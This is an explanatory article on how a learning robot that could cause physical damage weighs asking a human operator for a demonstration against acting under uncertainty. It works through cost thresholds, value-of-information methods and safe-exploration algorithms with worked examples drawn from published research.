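# When a robot that can cause damage should ask for a demonstration and when it should act under uncertainty

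## What does the robot have to choose between?

A learning robot derives its behaviour from records of humans doing the work or from its own past attempts, whereas most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Sooner or later it meets a situation that its data did not cover, and it may be unable to predict what its next action will do. It can act anyway and learn from the result, which risks damage, or it can stop and record a human doing the job, which takes the human's time. Acting is riskier when the robot is strong or fast, or works close to people.

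### Policies, ignorance and chance

A robot's *policy*, written π, is a function that maps each state to an action. A state is what the robot's sensors detect about the robot and its surroundings. An action can be anything from a small motor command to a whole step, such as grasping a crate.

The robot can be unsure of an outcome because of chance or because of *model uncertainty*, its ignorance of what its actions will do. Chance determines whether a loose castor catches on a crack in the floor, and nobody could tell in advance. Model uncertainty arises when, for example, the robot has never lifted a type of drum and does not know whether such drums are usually full. Roboticists commonly call chance "aleatoric" and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty, a division that *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes as typical in robot perception and planning. According to *Uncertainty in Physics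 and AI* (2026), more data or better modelling can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Human help also mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. An operator cannot make the castor more predictable, though she may show the robot a route that avoids the crack.

Collecting more data reduces a robot's uncertainty only if the data bear on what it is uncertain about. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example. A hidden coin flip determines what happens in region 1 but doesn't affect region 0, and all the learner's data come from region 0. However much of this data the learner collects, its uncertainty about region 1 stays at one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. A single observation from region 1 would remove that uncertainty entirely. Similarly, a robot that has driven over dry concrete ten thousand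 times may know no more about the oily ramp than it did on its first day.

The case is deliberately extreme. If a small share η of the routine data comes from the other region, the ignorance shrinks, but Young proves that the number of observations needed grows as 1/η. For a situation that occurs once in ten thousand tasks, the wait is therefore very long. The robot has to get the useful observation from the ramp itself, either by driving onto it or by having somebody show it how.

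### Trying and being shown

Driving onto the ramp to find out what happens is *exploration*, which means acting to learn what an action does. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its policy according to numerical rewards, depends on exploration. In a *demonstration*, a human carries out the task, or the next part of it, while the robot records each situation and the action the human took there. The human who demonstrates or takes over is the *operator*. Theory papers use "mentor" or "expert" for the same role.

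Demonstrations vary a good deal in length. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they nearly always cover a longer stretch than corrections do, such as a whole episode (one attempt at a task from start to finish). Other researchers count a single action in a single state as a demonstration. Two papers may therefore each report "100 demonstrations" even though their operators did very different amounts of work.

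The idea of a learner that decides when to ask goes back at least to Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), in which a program asked for advice when all its available actions looked about equally good. In Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), the learner paused and requested a demonstration in unfamiliar states, far from anything a teacher had shown it, and in ambiguous states, where earlier demonstrations pointed to different actions.

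Corrections, vetoes and yes/no confirmations also bring in a human, but they do different work.

To correct a robot, a teacher usually supervises while it attempts the task and steps in to change its motion, for instance by pushing the arm onto a better path, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch ξ of the robot's own movement, such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. A demonstration comes from the human's own policy and does not depend on any attempt by the robot. This difference matters for safety because the robot has to make an imperfect attempt before anyone can correct it, which is tolerable when the mistake is a clumsy grip but much less so when the arm is swinging towards someone's head.

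A veto blocks an action before it takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested vetoes on a program learning to play Atari games. A human overseer watched every frame and substituted a safe action whenever the program was about to do something catastrophic. The overseer needed no skill at the games, because the researchers had chosen only catastrophes that could be avoided by changing the action at the last moment. Vetoes show the robot what it must not do but convey little about how to do the job well, and they require someone to keep watching.

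With a yes/no confirmation, the robot proposes an action and the operator approves or refuses it. This is similar to what the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls evaluative feedback, in which the human judges how well the robot performs and need not be able to do the task. Confirmation requires less of the operator than a demonstration does, but it also gives the robot less information, because a "no" rules out one action and leaves all the others open. A robot taught by evaluation has to rely more heavily on its own exploration, the survey notes, and this is a serious drawback when exploration is dangerous.

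### The Heaven or Hell problem

Trial and error works well in simulators and games, where a mistake does no harm and the program can start again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small puzzle, "Heaven or Hell", to show why trial and error is unreliable elsewhere. A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The learner cannot undo either action, and it cannot observe anything beforehand that would tell them apart.

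No learning method can guarantee a better than even chance of reaching Heaven. Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability p, and that there are two possible worlds, identical except that the outcomes of the two actions are swapped. The learner gets no evidence until it has made the only choice that matters, so p is the same in both worlds. It therefore reaches Heaven with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is no greater than one half.

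Doing nothing does not solve the problem either. If the learner has this as a third action, it can certainly keep out of Hell, but it then gives up Heaven in both worlds. Similarly, a real robot that is kept switched off does no work, although, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) remark in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, it would trivially satisfy the safety standards.

Hell in the puzzle stands for *irreparable damage*, harm that no later good performance can make up for. Plaut and colleagues call errors that cause such damage catastrophes, and give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also point out that some earlier theory avoided the difficulty by using a lenient measure, which compared the learner only with the best that was still possible after its mistakes. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so a learner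 stuck there counts as performing perfectly by that measure.

Saunders and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their Atari experiments. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A program with no human oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games. A second program trained first with a human blocking its catastrophic actions, then without blocking but with a penalty for each catastrophe. It caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped entirely. In Pong, it kept forgetting the penalty and had to cause the catastrophe again from time to time to relearn it. The counts come from video games and 2017 learning algorithms, so they do not carry over to a present-day robot, but the underlying argument holds up better. Without prior knowledge, a learner of this type avoids a catastrophic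 action only if it has already tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized.

Heaven or Hell is hard largely because the agent has no prior knowledge, so providing some is one way out. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing theory by what it assumes to escape the problem. Most of it assumes that the learner can recover from any error. A smaller body of work gives the learner enough knowledge in advance, such as a list of the forbidden actions or one policy that is known to be safe. The remaining approach is outside help, in which a mentor who can tell the good action from the bad one shows the learner which to take, so the learner never has to try the bad one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes the problem as hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying. Help doesn't always work, since the mentor has to know the answer, and in some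 settings a learner that asks only rarely provably fails.

### The same uncertainty in a more dangerous machine

Real robots seldom face a choice as stark as Heaven or Hell, and how close they come to it depends on how much damage they can do. Two robots on an unfamiliar route might each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping into someone. One is a light plastic arm on a slow base, and the other is carrying a steel drum at walking pace. Only the second has much reason to stop and call for help, because the greater the possible damage, the lower the chance of it needs to be for asking to be better than acting.

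Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested this choice in simulation in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2020). A robot arm had to push a block across a table, and before each attempt the system chose between a human operator and a policy that it was still learning. Each demonstration carried a penalty of 1 unit. The researchers set the penalty for a failure at 3, 5 and then 7 units, keeping the task and the learning method the same. Over 1,200 attempts, the system asked for an average of 281, 332 and 421 demonstrations respectively. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 52 and 74, so the increase from 281 to 332 is less certain than the overall rise. Requests rose because, with a larger penalty for failure, the system needs a higher estimated chance of success before it lets the robot act alone.

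For a collision with a person, part of the damage is a matter of mechanics. In the model behind the international guidance on robots that share space with people, which Zanella and colleagues reconstruct, the energy that goes into the person's body is

E = ½ · (m_R · m_H) / (m_R + m_H) · v²

where m_R is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact, m_H the effective mass of the body part it hits, and v their relative speed. With a robot of 3 kg, a body part of 1 kg and a speed of 1 metre per second, that comes to about 0.38 joules. Doubling the speed quadruples it to 1.5 joules. Making the robot ten times heavier raises it only to about 0.48 joules, because a light body part that is free to move gets pushed along instead of absorbing the whole blow. The model leaves out outside forces, so it does not describe a person pinned against a wall, for whom a heavy robot is a much worse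 prospect.

Besides energy, the harm an arm can do depends on which part of the body it hits and what tool it holds. The guidance sets separate limits on force and pressure for different regions of the body, drawing on pain tests with 100 adults, so it matters whether the arm passes at the height of a hand or a face. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight arm with sharp tools, such as a screwdriver or a knife, and drove it into soft material, including lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools went in deep. An arm built to be gentle can still injure someone if it holds a blade, and the 2025 revision of the standard ISO 10218-2 reflects this. As Zanella and colleagues explain, engineers can now validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by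 itself.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Newer robots are starting to work outside the cages that kept older ones away from people. In November 2025, Futurism reported that a former safety engineer at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, had sued over his dismissal. He alleges that the company's robots could fracture a human skull, and that one of them malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. These are claims in his lawsuit, not court findings.

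### A workshop robot

An invented example will help in comparing the two costs. A mobile arm carries loads through a workshop where people and expensive machines are also at work. It does 1,000 tasks a day, and before or during any of them it can stop and call an operator. The figures are made up:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The operator gives a demonstration (about two minutes of operator time) | 1 unit |
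| The robot drops a load | 5 units |
| The robot strikes a person or wrecks a machine | 100,000 units |

The ratio of 1 to 5 follows Rigter and colleagues, who used it in most of their experiments. They used both numbers to represent human time, 1 for giving a demonstration and 5 for rescuing the robot after a failure. A dropped load fits this scheme because somebody has to pick it up.

The 100,000-unit penalty for striking a person is harder to justify. Saunders and colleagues distinguish poor actions from catastrophic ones, which a human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances. By that definition, no finite penalty would be right. The example uses one anyway because there is otherwise no way to weigh a small chance of a serious accident against two minutes of an operator's time, and someone other than the robot has to choose the number.

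On most days, most of the 1,000 tasks are routine. But one day a pallet blocks the usual aisle. The detour passes a workbench where someone is bending down, and the robot has never carried a load along that route.

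## When is a demonstration worth its price?

On the detour past the workbench, the robot can carry on or call the operator, and each choice has an expected cost. Let p be the chance that the robot causes damage if it acts, p_h the chance that the operator causes the same damage while demonstrating, D the cost of the damage and c the price of asking. The price covers the operator's time and whatever the workshop loses while the robot waits for her. Acting costs p·D on average. Asking costs c + p_h·D, because the workshop pays the price for certain and the operator may still make a mistake. Asking is therefore cheaper when

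(p − p_h)·D > c

Solving for p gives the *break-even probability*, p_h + c/D, which is the chance of damage above which asking is cheaper than acting.

### Two thresholds for one robot

If the operator never causes damage, the break-even probability is c/D, the loss from a demonstration divided by the loss from the damage. In the workshop, a demonstration is a loss of 1 unit and a dropped load is a loss of 5, so the threshold for a drop is 1/5. The threshold for striking a person or wrecking a machine is 1/100,000. The robot should therefore carry a load itself when it has a one-in-ten chance of dropping it, but ask for a demonstration when it has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting someone.

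When an action could cause both kinds of damage, their expected losses add up. If the robot has a 0.1 chance of dropping its load on the detour, the expected loss from that alone is half a unit. A collision risk of 0.000005 adds another half unit, bringing the total to one unit, above which asking is the better choice.

Now suppose the operator is at the far end of the building and other robots are queueing behind this one, so the loss from asking is 4 units instead of 1. The threshold for a drop rises to 0.8, and the robot should hardly ever ask about drops. The threshold for a collision also rises fourfold, but only to 0.00004, so the robot should still ask about possible collisions with people almost as often as before.

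The operator's mistakes also raise the threshold. Pathak and Krishna (2026) work out an example in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, in which a simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must choose a repair, either by acting on its own diagnosis or by first asking a human one question. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 10 more, and the question costs 3. The human names the true cause 80% of the time, names a wrong cause 5% of the time, and gives a useless answer 15% of the time, in which case the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability r, acting costs 11 − 10r on average and asking costs 6 − 1.5r. The two are equal at r ≈ 0.588, so the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds about 0.41. If the human were always right, the threshold would be 0.30.

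The price of asking matters even more in this example. At a price of 1, the robot should ask if it is less than 82% likely to be right. At a price of 6, it should ask only if it is less than 24% likely to be right, and at a price of 10 it should never ask.

A robot may also be able to decline the job, for instance by putting the load down and taking another. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, about 95%. It should refuse when that probability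 is below 2/5 and ask when it is in between. Derner tested the method on written instructions, with no robot moving. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per item, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives.

Pathak and Krishna credit the threshold to Howard's work on the value of information, and Derner traces it to classifiers that may decline to answer. The threshold has to be calculated explicitly, because a language model that is told the costs does not necessarily act on them. Pathak and Krishna told six open vision-language models, which take in both images and text, what a question would cost. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whether the cost was 1 or 10. Llama-3.2 asked in 19 to 29% of cases at every cost, even when the cost was low enough that it should always have asked. The tests used about 35 failures of each type, and the models were fairly small, so larger ones may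 do better.

Being able to ask for help can still benefit a model that uses the option imperfectly. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of simulated tests for robots controlled by AI models, mean costs on electrical tasks were 13.5 to 27.5% lower when the models could request assistance. But the effect varied between models, with GPT-4o's cost per episode rising from 10,200 to 10,750 and GPT-4o mini's falling from 10,100 to 5,800.

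A simpler rule is to ask after a fixed number of failures in a row. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested this on a small home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. The arm kept trying for as long as it could reach the cube under one rule, and also called for help after two consecutive failures under the other. With the second rule, it asked for help about twice as often per success and saved no robot time. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, so failures did not come in runs. A failure was therefore weak evidence about p, which should determine whether to ask. The experiment was small, with five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time, and most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

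### What later tasks gain

So far the demonstration has had to pay for itself on a single task. But the robot also records it, and may do better on later tasks as a result. Let L be the cost that the demonstration is expected to save on those tasks, over and above what the robot would have learned by trying. The rule becomes

(p − p_h)·D + L > c

Suppose a new type of drum arrives and the robot has a 0.1 chance of dropping it. The expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, which is less than the loss from a demonstration, so the robot should not ask if it will handle only one drum. Now suppose one demonstration would cut the chance to 0.02 for every later drum, and the robot would learn nothing useful from its own attempt. The demonstration then reduces the expected loss by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 units for each later drum, so the robot should ask if at least two more drums will follow.

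When damage would be severe, L can be large even if the improvement is tiny. A demonstration that lowered the chance of a collision by one in a million on each of 1,000 later trips would be worth 100 units. Nobody could measure such a small improvement directly, so in practice this part of the sum has to be estimated by judgement.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, built a planner that takes the value of learning into account. For each object on a list of objects to move, their robot can use a skill it already has, ask the human to teach it a new one, or ask the human to do the job. It can also ask where the person wants the object to go. The planner borrows a method from operations research for deciding where to build warehouses. Teaching a skill, like building a warehouse, takes a fixed effort at the start, and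 the robot can then use the skill for every similar task that follows.

In their simplest experiment, a simulated robot moved 15 objects of up to nine kinds around a grid. Moving an object cost 80 if the human did it and 10 if the robot did, and a question about preferences cost 20. The researchers set the cost of teaching a skill at 50, 100 and then 200. At 50, teaching a skill, asking about the preference and using the skill once cost 80 in total, the same as having the human move the object. At 100, the total for one object was 130 against 80, but for two objects of the same kind it was 140 against 160. At 200, the robot had to use a skill on at least four objects before the total was lower than having the human move them. These sums leave out the chance that the robot fails, but they fit what the planner did. It requested an average of 4.43 demonstrations per sequence when teaching cost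 50, 4.13 at 100 and 0.37 at 200.

For comparison, the researchers ran a method modelled on Chernova and Veloso's, in which the robot asks whenever it is uncertain. Uncertainty showed where the robot lacked a skill, but not whether the skill was worth having. The robot requested 6.87 demonstrations per sequence at every price. At the highest price, its total cost was 1,661, compared with 1,158 for the planner.

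On a physical conveyor, the planner had an average cost of 870 over four runs, compared with 1,075 for the strongest competing method. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn to handle a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. The planner lowered its estimate of the chance that teaching would work and assigned all the mugs to the human, while the competing method kept asking for more lessons. The planner's calculations require a list of upcoming tasks, which a workshop with a delivery schedule might have but which would be harder to get for a robot in a home.

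### Expected Myopic Gain

The value of learning is harder to calculate when the robot doesn't know what the answer will be. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, offer a way to price a question before asking it. Their agent has a probability distribution μ over possible models of the world, each of which specifies what every action leads to and what reward follows. Its current policy, π_old, is the one with the highest expected reward under μ. If it asks question q and gets answer o, the distribution changes to μ′ and a different policy, π_new, may become the best. The gain from that answer is

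Gain(q, o) = E_μ′[value of π_new] − E_μ′[value of π_old]

where E_μ′ is the average over the possible worlds, weighted by how likely they are after the answer. Both terms use μ′, and a small example shows why. The workshop robot can drive up a ramp or take a longer route that costs 1 unit in lost time. There is a 0.15 chance that the ramp is oily, in which case the robot will drop its load, at a cost of 5. The ramp costs 0.75 on average, so without further information the robot takes it. Now the operator tells it that the ramp is oily. The best remaining choice is the longer route at a cost of 1, which is worse than the 0.75 the robot expected before it asked. A comparison with that earlier expectation would make the answer look harmful. In fact the ramp would have cost 5, so the answer saved 4.

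The robot cannot know the answer in advance, so it averages the gain over all possible answers, weighted by their probability. If the operator reports that the ramp is dry (probability 0.85), the robot takes the ramp as it would have done anyway and gains nothing. Otherwise (probability 0.15), it gains 4 units. The expected gain is 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.6 units, which is the most the robot should give up to find out. A quick call that uses 0.5 units is worth making, but a full demonstration that uses 1 unit is not, unless it also helps with later tasks.

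Cohn and colleagues' agent calculates the expected gain from each possible question minus its price, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Cohn and colleagues prove that this is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question in its current state and, after the answer, commits to a policy that it never changes. The method is "myopic" because it ignores anything the agent may learn later.

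They tested it in two small simulated worlds. In the "tree", the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four states, worth 0, 0.4 or 1. The "grid" has nine squares, including a goal worth 1 and two hazards worth −10 and −2. The agent was unsure where its actions would take it and could ask about one of them. The researchers sampled 10,000 possible worlds in each of ten experiments and measured how much reward the answer added on average:

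| World | Random question | Question chosen by expected gain | Best single question, picked with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 |
| Grid | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 |

Each value is also the most the agent should give up to ask that question. In the tree, where a poor choice can lose at most 1, this limit is about 0.02. In the grid it is 0.715, about 35 times as high, and the best question concerns the square where a misstep loses the most.

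A robot at work will usually break both of the optimality conditions, and Cohn and colleagues tested what happens then. When the agent also received one unexpected piece of information after its question, the question added only 0.0164 in the tree, although the method had estimated 0.0212. With two extra pieces, it added 0.0121. A robot that keeps learning on the job will therefore tend to overestimate a question's value if it treats each one as its only chance to learn. The value of further questions also fell as the agent asked more, so at any fixed price it should eventually stop asking.

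Waiting to ask can also help. In one version of the grid experiment, the agent postponed its question until the answer could change its next action. This raised the value from 0.715 to 0.869, because by then the agent knew which hazard it was near. When the agent was unsure about rewards instead of movements, waiting made no difference. A robot near people has less freedom to wait, because the operator may need time to respond. Cohn, Durfee and Singh point out in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* that an agent facing such a delay also has to decide how to behave until the answer arrives.

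The questions in these experiments were about facts, such as where an action leads. Asking "what would you do here?" is closer to asking for a demonstration. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) found that choosing such questions by their expected gain tended to produce more valuable ones than choosing them by how much they reduced the agent's uncertainty about its policy. This difference matters for methods that measure a question's benefit as information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) proves that a robot using such a method should stop asking exactly when the cost of even its best question exceeds the information it would bring. But an answer can be informative without changing anything the robot does, in which case the question's expected gain is zero.

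### Choosing who takes the next attempt

Expected Myopic Gain needs a model of the whole task, which is hard to obtain for a physical robot. Rigter and colleagues, whose block-pushing robot made more requests when the penalty for failure was higher, use a framework that needs much less. Before each attempt, it predicts how likely the robot is to succeed from its starting position, then gives control to whichever controller appears to have the lowest expected penalty. The controllers are the operator, the learned policy and, in some experiments, a pre-programmed routine.

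The prediction comes from a count of successes and failures. If every attempt started from the same state, the estimated chance of success would be roughly the share of past successes, and a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, would describe how uncertain that estimate was. Real attempts never start from exactly the same state. Rigter and colleagues therefore use a correlated beta process, in which each past outcome counts according to how similar its state was to the present one:

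K(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / l)

The weight K is 1 for an identical state and falls towards 0 as the states grow apart, at a rate set by l. The framework adds the weighted successes to a starting value a₀ to get a, and the weighted failures to a starting value b₀ to get b. The estimated chance of success is a/(a + b), and its standard deviation shrinks as a and b grow.

Suppose the robot has recorded three successes from very similar states, each with a weight of 0.9, and one failure from a less similar state, with a weight of 0.5. Adding these weights to Rigter and colleagues' starting values, a₀ = 0.245 for successes and b₀ = 0.0612 for failures, gives totals of 2.945 and 0.561. The estimated probability of success is then 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For the policy that is still learning, only the last 50 attempts count, because older ones are weak evidence of its present ability.

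The framework then estimates what each controller would cost. For the operator this is simply the price of a demonstration, because the researchers assumed that she always succeeds. For an autonomous controller it is

(1 − p̂ − w·σ̂) · c_f

where p̂ is the estimated chance of success, σ̂ its standard deviation, c_f the cost of a failure and w a weight that the designer chooses. The cheapest option takes the attempt. Afterwards the framework records the outcome, and the learned policy trains on the new data, including any demonstration.

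In block pushing, the operator took 23% of the attempts at a failure cost of 3, 28% at 5 and 35% at 7. The total costs were 629, 820 and 1,067. Subtracting the cost of the demonstrations from each total and dividing by the failure cost gives about 116, 98 and 92 failures. Raising the failure cost from 3 to 7 therefore added 140 demonstrations and prevented only about 24 failures, or nearly six demonstrations per failure prevented.

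An alternative is to give all the demonstrations at the start and then let the robot act alone. In block pushing, with a failure cost of 5, this led to a cost of 934 to 1,029, depending on the number of demonstrations, compared with 758 to 820 for the framework. In a simpler simulated task, driving through a gap, giving 130 demonstrations at the start led to a slightly lower cost than asking along the way (349 compared with 358 or more). But the right number was hard to guess, and with only 70 demonstrations the cost was 517.

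Rigter and colleagues also tested the framework on a real wheeled robot that had to get through a partly closed door. Over 400 attempts, the robot requested 142 demonstrations and had a total cost of 442, which implies 60 failures. When it was given the same number of demonstrations at the start, the total cost was 517, which implies 75 failures. They ran each method only once, and the simulated results varied a good deal between runs, so the difference of 15 failures could partly be luck.

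### Optimism and pessimism

The formula for an autonomous controller subtracts the uncertainty σ̂ from the chance of failure, so it treats an action as less likely to fail when the robot knows less about it. This optimism is deliberate and comes from upper-confidence-bound algorithms, a standard way of choosing among options of unknown value. A pessimistic rule would add the uncertainty instead, and an expected-cost rule would leave it out.

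For example, a robot might have an estimated success probability of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the weight is 1 and a demonstration carries a penalty of 1 unit, the robot asks for one when the estimated penalty for acting is above 1.

| Cost of a failure | Optimistic rule | Expected-cost rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, act | 0.25, act | 0.50, act |
| 15 | 0, act | 0.75, act | 1.50, ask |
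| 50 | 0, act | 2.50, ask | 5.00, ask |

The pessimistic rule switches to asking at a failure cost of 10, and the expected-cost rule switches at 20. The optimistic rule never switches because it sets the probability of failure to 1 − 0.95 − 0.05 = 0, so the robot would act even at a failure cost of 100,000.

A policy the robot has never tried is a more extreme case. Rigter and colleagues' starting values imply an estimated success of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.35. At a weight of 1, the chance of failure in the formula is therefore 1 − 0.8 − 0.35 = −0.15. This makes the estimated cost negative for any failure cost, so the robot always makes the first attempt itself. The optimistic rule corrects itself quickly, but only after a failure. If the first attempt fails and the framework counts that failure at full weight, the estimated cost from the same state, with a failure cost of 5, rises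 to about 2.8 and the robot asks for a demonstration.

That is a sensible way to learn about dropped loads. A drop has a failure cost of 5 units, the robot will carry thousands more loads, and it can find out how good it is only by trying. Under the other two rules, the robot can keep asking for demonstrations forever. With the same starting values and a failure cost of 5, the pessimistic estimate for an untried policy is 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, so the robot asks. The demonstration improves the policy but adds nothing to the record of the policy's own attempts, so the estimate stays at 2.75 and the robot asks again. The same happens under the expected-cost rule at a failure cost of 7, where the estimate is 1.4.

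More optimism does lead to more failures. In the simulated driving task, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 cut demonstrations from 144 to 67 but raised failures from about 43 to about 74, and the total cost rose. In block pushing, which took longer to learn, the same change cut demonstrations from 376 to 220 and raised failures from about 83 to 108, and the total cost fell slightly. Rigter and colleagues conclude that a robot should be optimistic in difficult tasks, where it needs experience of its own, and more cautious in simple ones.

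If there is nothing further to learn, a decision-maker who cares only about average cost should use the expected-cost rule, because the average damage is p̂·D however uncertain p̂ is. The optimistic discount can therefore be seen as a rough stand-in for the value of learning by trying. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that averages are a natural guide when a policy runs many times, because good and bad luck even out. Errors in the robot's model don't even out in this way, because a robot that underestimates its chance of hitting someone does so on every one of the day's 1,000 tasks.

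Pessimism is easiest to defend when the damage is irreparable, because the robot cannot use what it would learn from a failure. Rigter remarks that passengers would hardly be reassured to hear that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes. He also notes that a robot that plans for the worst case may perform worse in the vast majority of situations for the sake of a very unlikely one. For the workshop robot, performing worse means calling the operator when it could have managed alone, at 1 unit per call.

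A robot could use an optimistic estimate for the risk of dropping its load and a pessimistic one for the risk of hitting a person, and ask for a demonstration if either estimate is above the price of one. On the detour, suppose it puts its chance of dropping the load at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even the pessimistic estimate is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 units, so the risk of a drop doesn't justify a call. But the robot has never carried anything past that workbench and has no record that could put its chance of hitting the person there below one in 100,000, so it should stop and call the operator.

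## What can the robot learn by acting without risking serious damage?

The robot stopped short of the workbench because it had no record of its own driving on that route. It can learn how often it would hit someone only by driving, not by watching the operator drive past. Researchers have developed several ways for a robot to gain this experience while keeping the damage small or unlikely. Each depends on something the designer must know or assume beforehand.

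### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other and so recover from any error. A crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it was, so the assumption fails for many real machines. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the robot explore only where it is likely to be able to return. Suppose it explores with policy π_o and somebody recalls it at an unpredictable time T. The exploration is safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

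E_β[ Pr(robot gets home | π_o until T, then π_r) ] ≥ safety level

where E_β is the average over the worlds that the robot considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. The designer chooses the safety level, for example 0.98.

A single return policy has to work across all these worlds. For example, suppose a robot can drive down a ramp but not back up. The ramp leads to a basement with two doors, one to the way out and the other to a pit, and the robot has no idea which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it, so the rule forbids the ramp at any safety level above 0.5.

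Deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraint is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do this quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter constraint that a computer can check efficiently, which makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In one small test world, their method estimated the chance of getting stranded at twice its true value.

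They then simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Mars, using terrain data from orbit. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones, so a crater was a trap. The table gives the amount of uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) that the rover removed in 15,000 steps:

| Safety level | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
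| No constraint | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so the constrained rover learned more than twice as much, even at its most cautious setting. When the rover planned with an average of the possible worlds and ignored its uncertainty about them, it did as badly as with no constraint, even at a safety level of 0.98.

A level of 0.98 allows a 2% chance of not returning home, which is 2,000 times the workshop's break-even probability for striking a person. At a level of 1.0, the simulated rover could not explore safely.

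Being able to return is also a poor test of whether the robot has hurt anyone, since a robot that knocks somebody down can usually still drive back to its charger. The constraint covers injuries only if the robot's description of a state includes the condition of the people nearby, so that an injury makes the original state unreachable, just as a crash does. The designer has to anticipate this, and the robot needs a realistic estimate of how likely each action is to injure someone.

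### Growing a region known to be safe

The Mars rover could see the height of nearby ground before driving onto it. A robot may not be able to detect other hazards, such as a slippery floor, until it is on top of them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses this problem by assuming that danger varies smoothly from place to place, so a measurement in one spot limits how bad the next can be. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, needs a starting set of safe states, a map of where each move leads, and a limit L on how fast the measured quantity can change with distance.

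The algorithm estimates that quantity with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, including those the robot hasn't visited. The standard deviation is small near states the robot has measured and grows with distance from them. The algorithm then calculates a range, μ ± √β·σ, where β controls how cautious it is.

Suppose the workshop robot measures the floor's grip from the slip of its wheels. Grip runs from 0 to 10, anything below 4 is unsafe, and it changes by at most 2 points per metre. The floor consists of one-metre squares, and distance is the number of moves between them:

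| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The robot starts in A and knows that A and B are safe. After one measurement in A, the model puts the grip between 7 and 7.5 in A, between 5 and 9 in B and between 5 and 8 in D. A new square s counts as safe if, for some square s′ in the safe set,

l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l is the bottom of the range, d the distance and h the safety threshold. D is one metre from A, and 7 − 2 = 5, so D passes. C and E are two metres from A, which gives 7 − 4 = 3, and one metre from B, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. Both stay closed, and so does F.

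Next, the algorithm checks that the robot can reach D and return. If D lay below a kerb that the robot could roll down but not climb, and there was no other safe way out, the algorithm would exclude D no matter how good the grip was.

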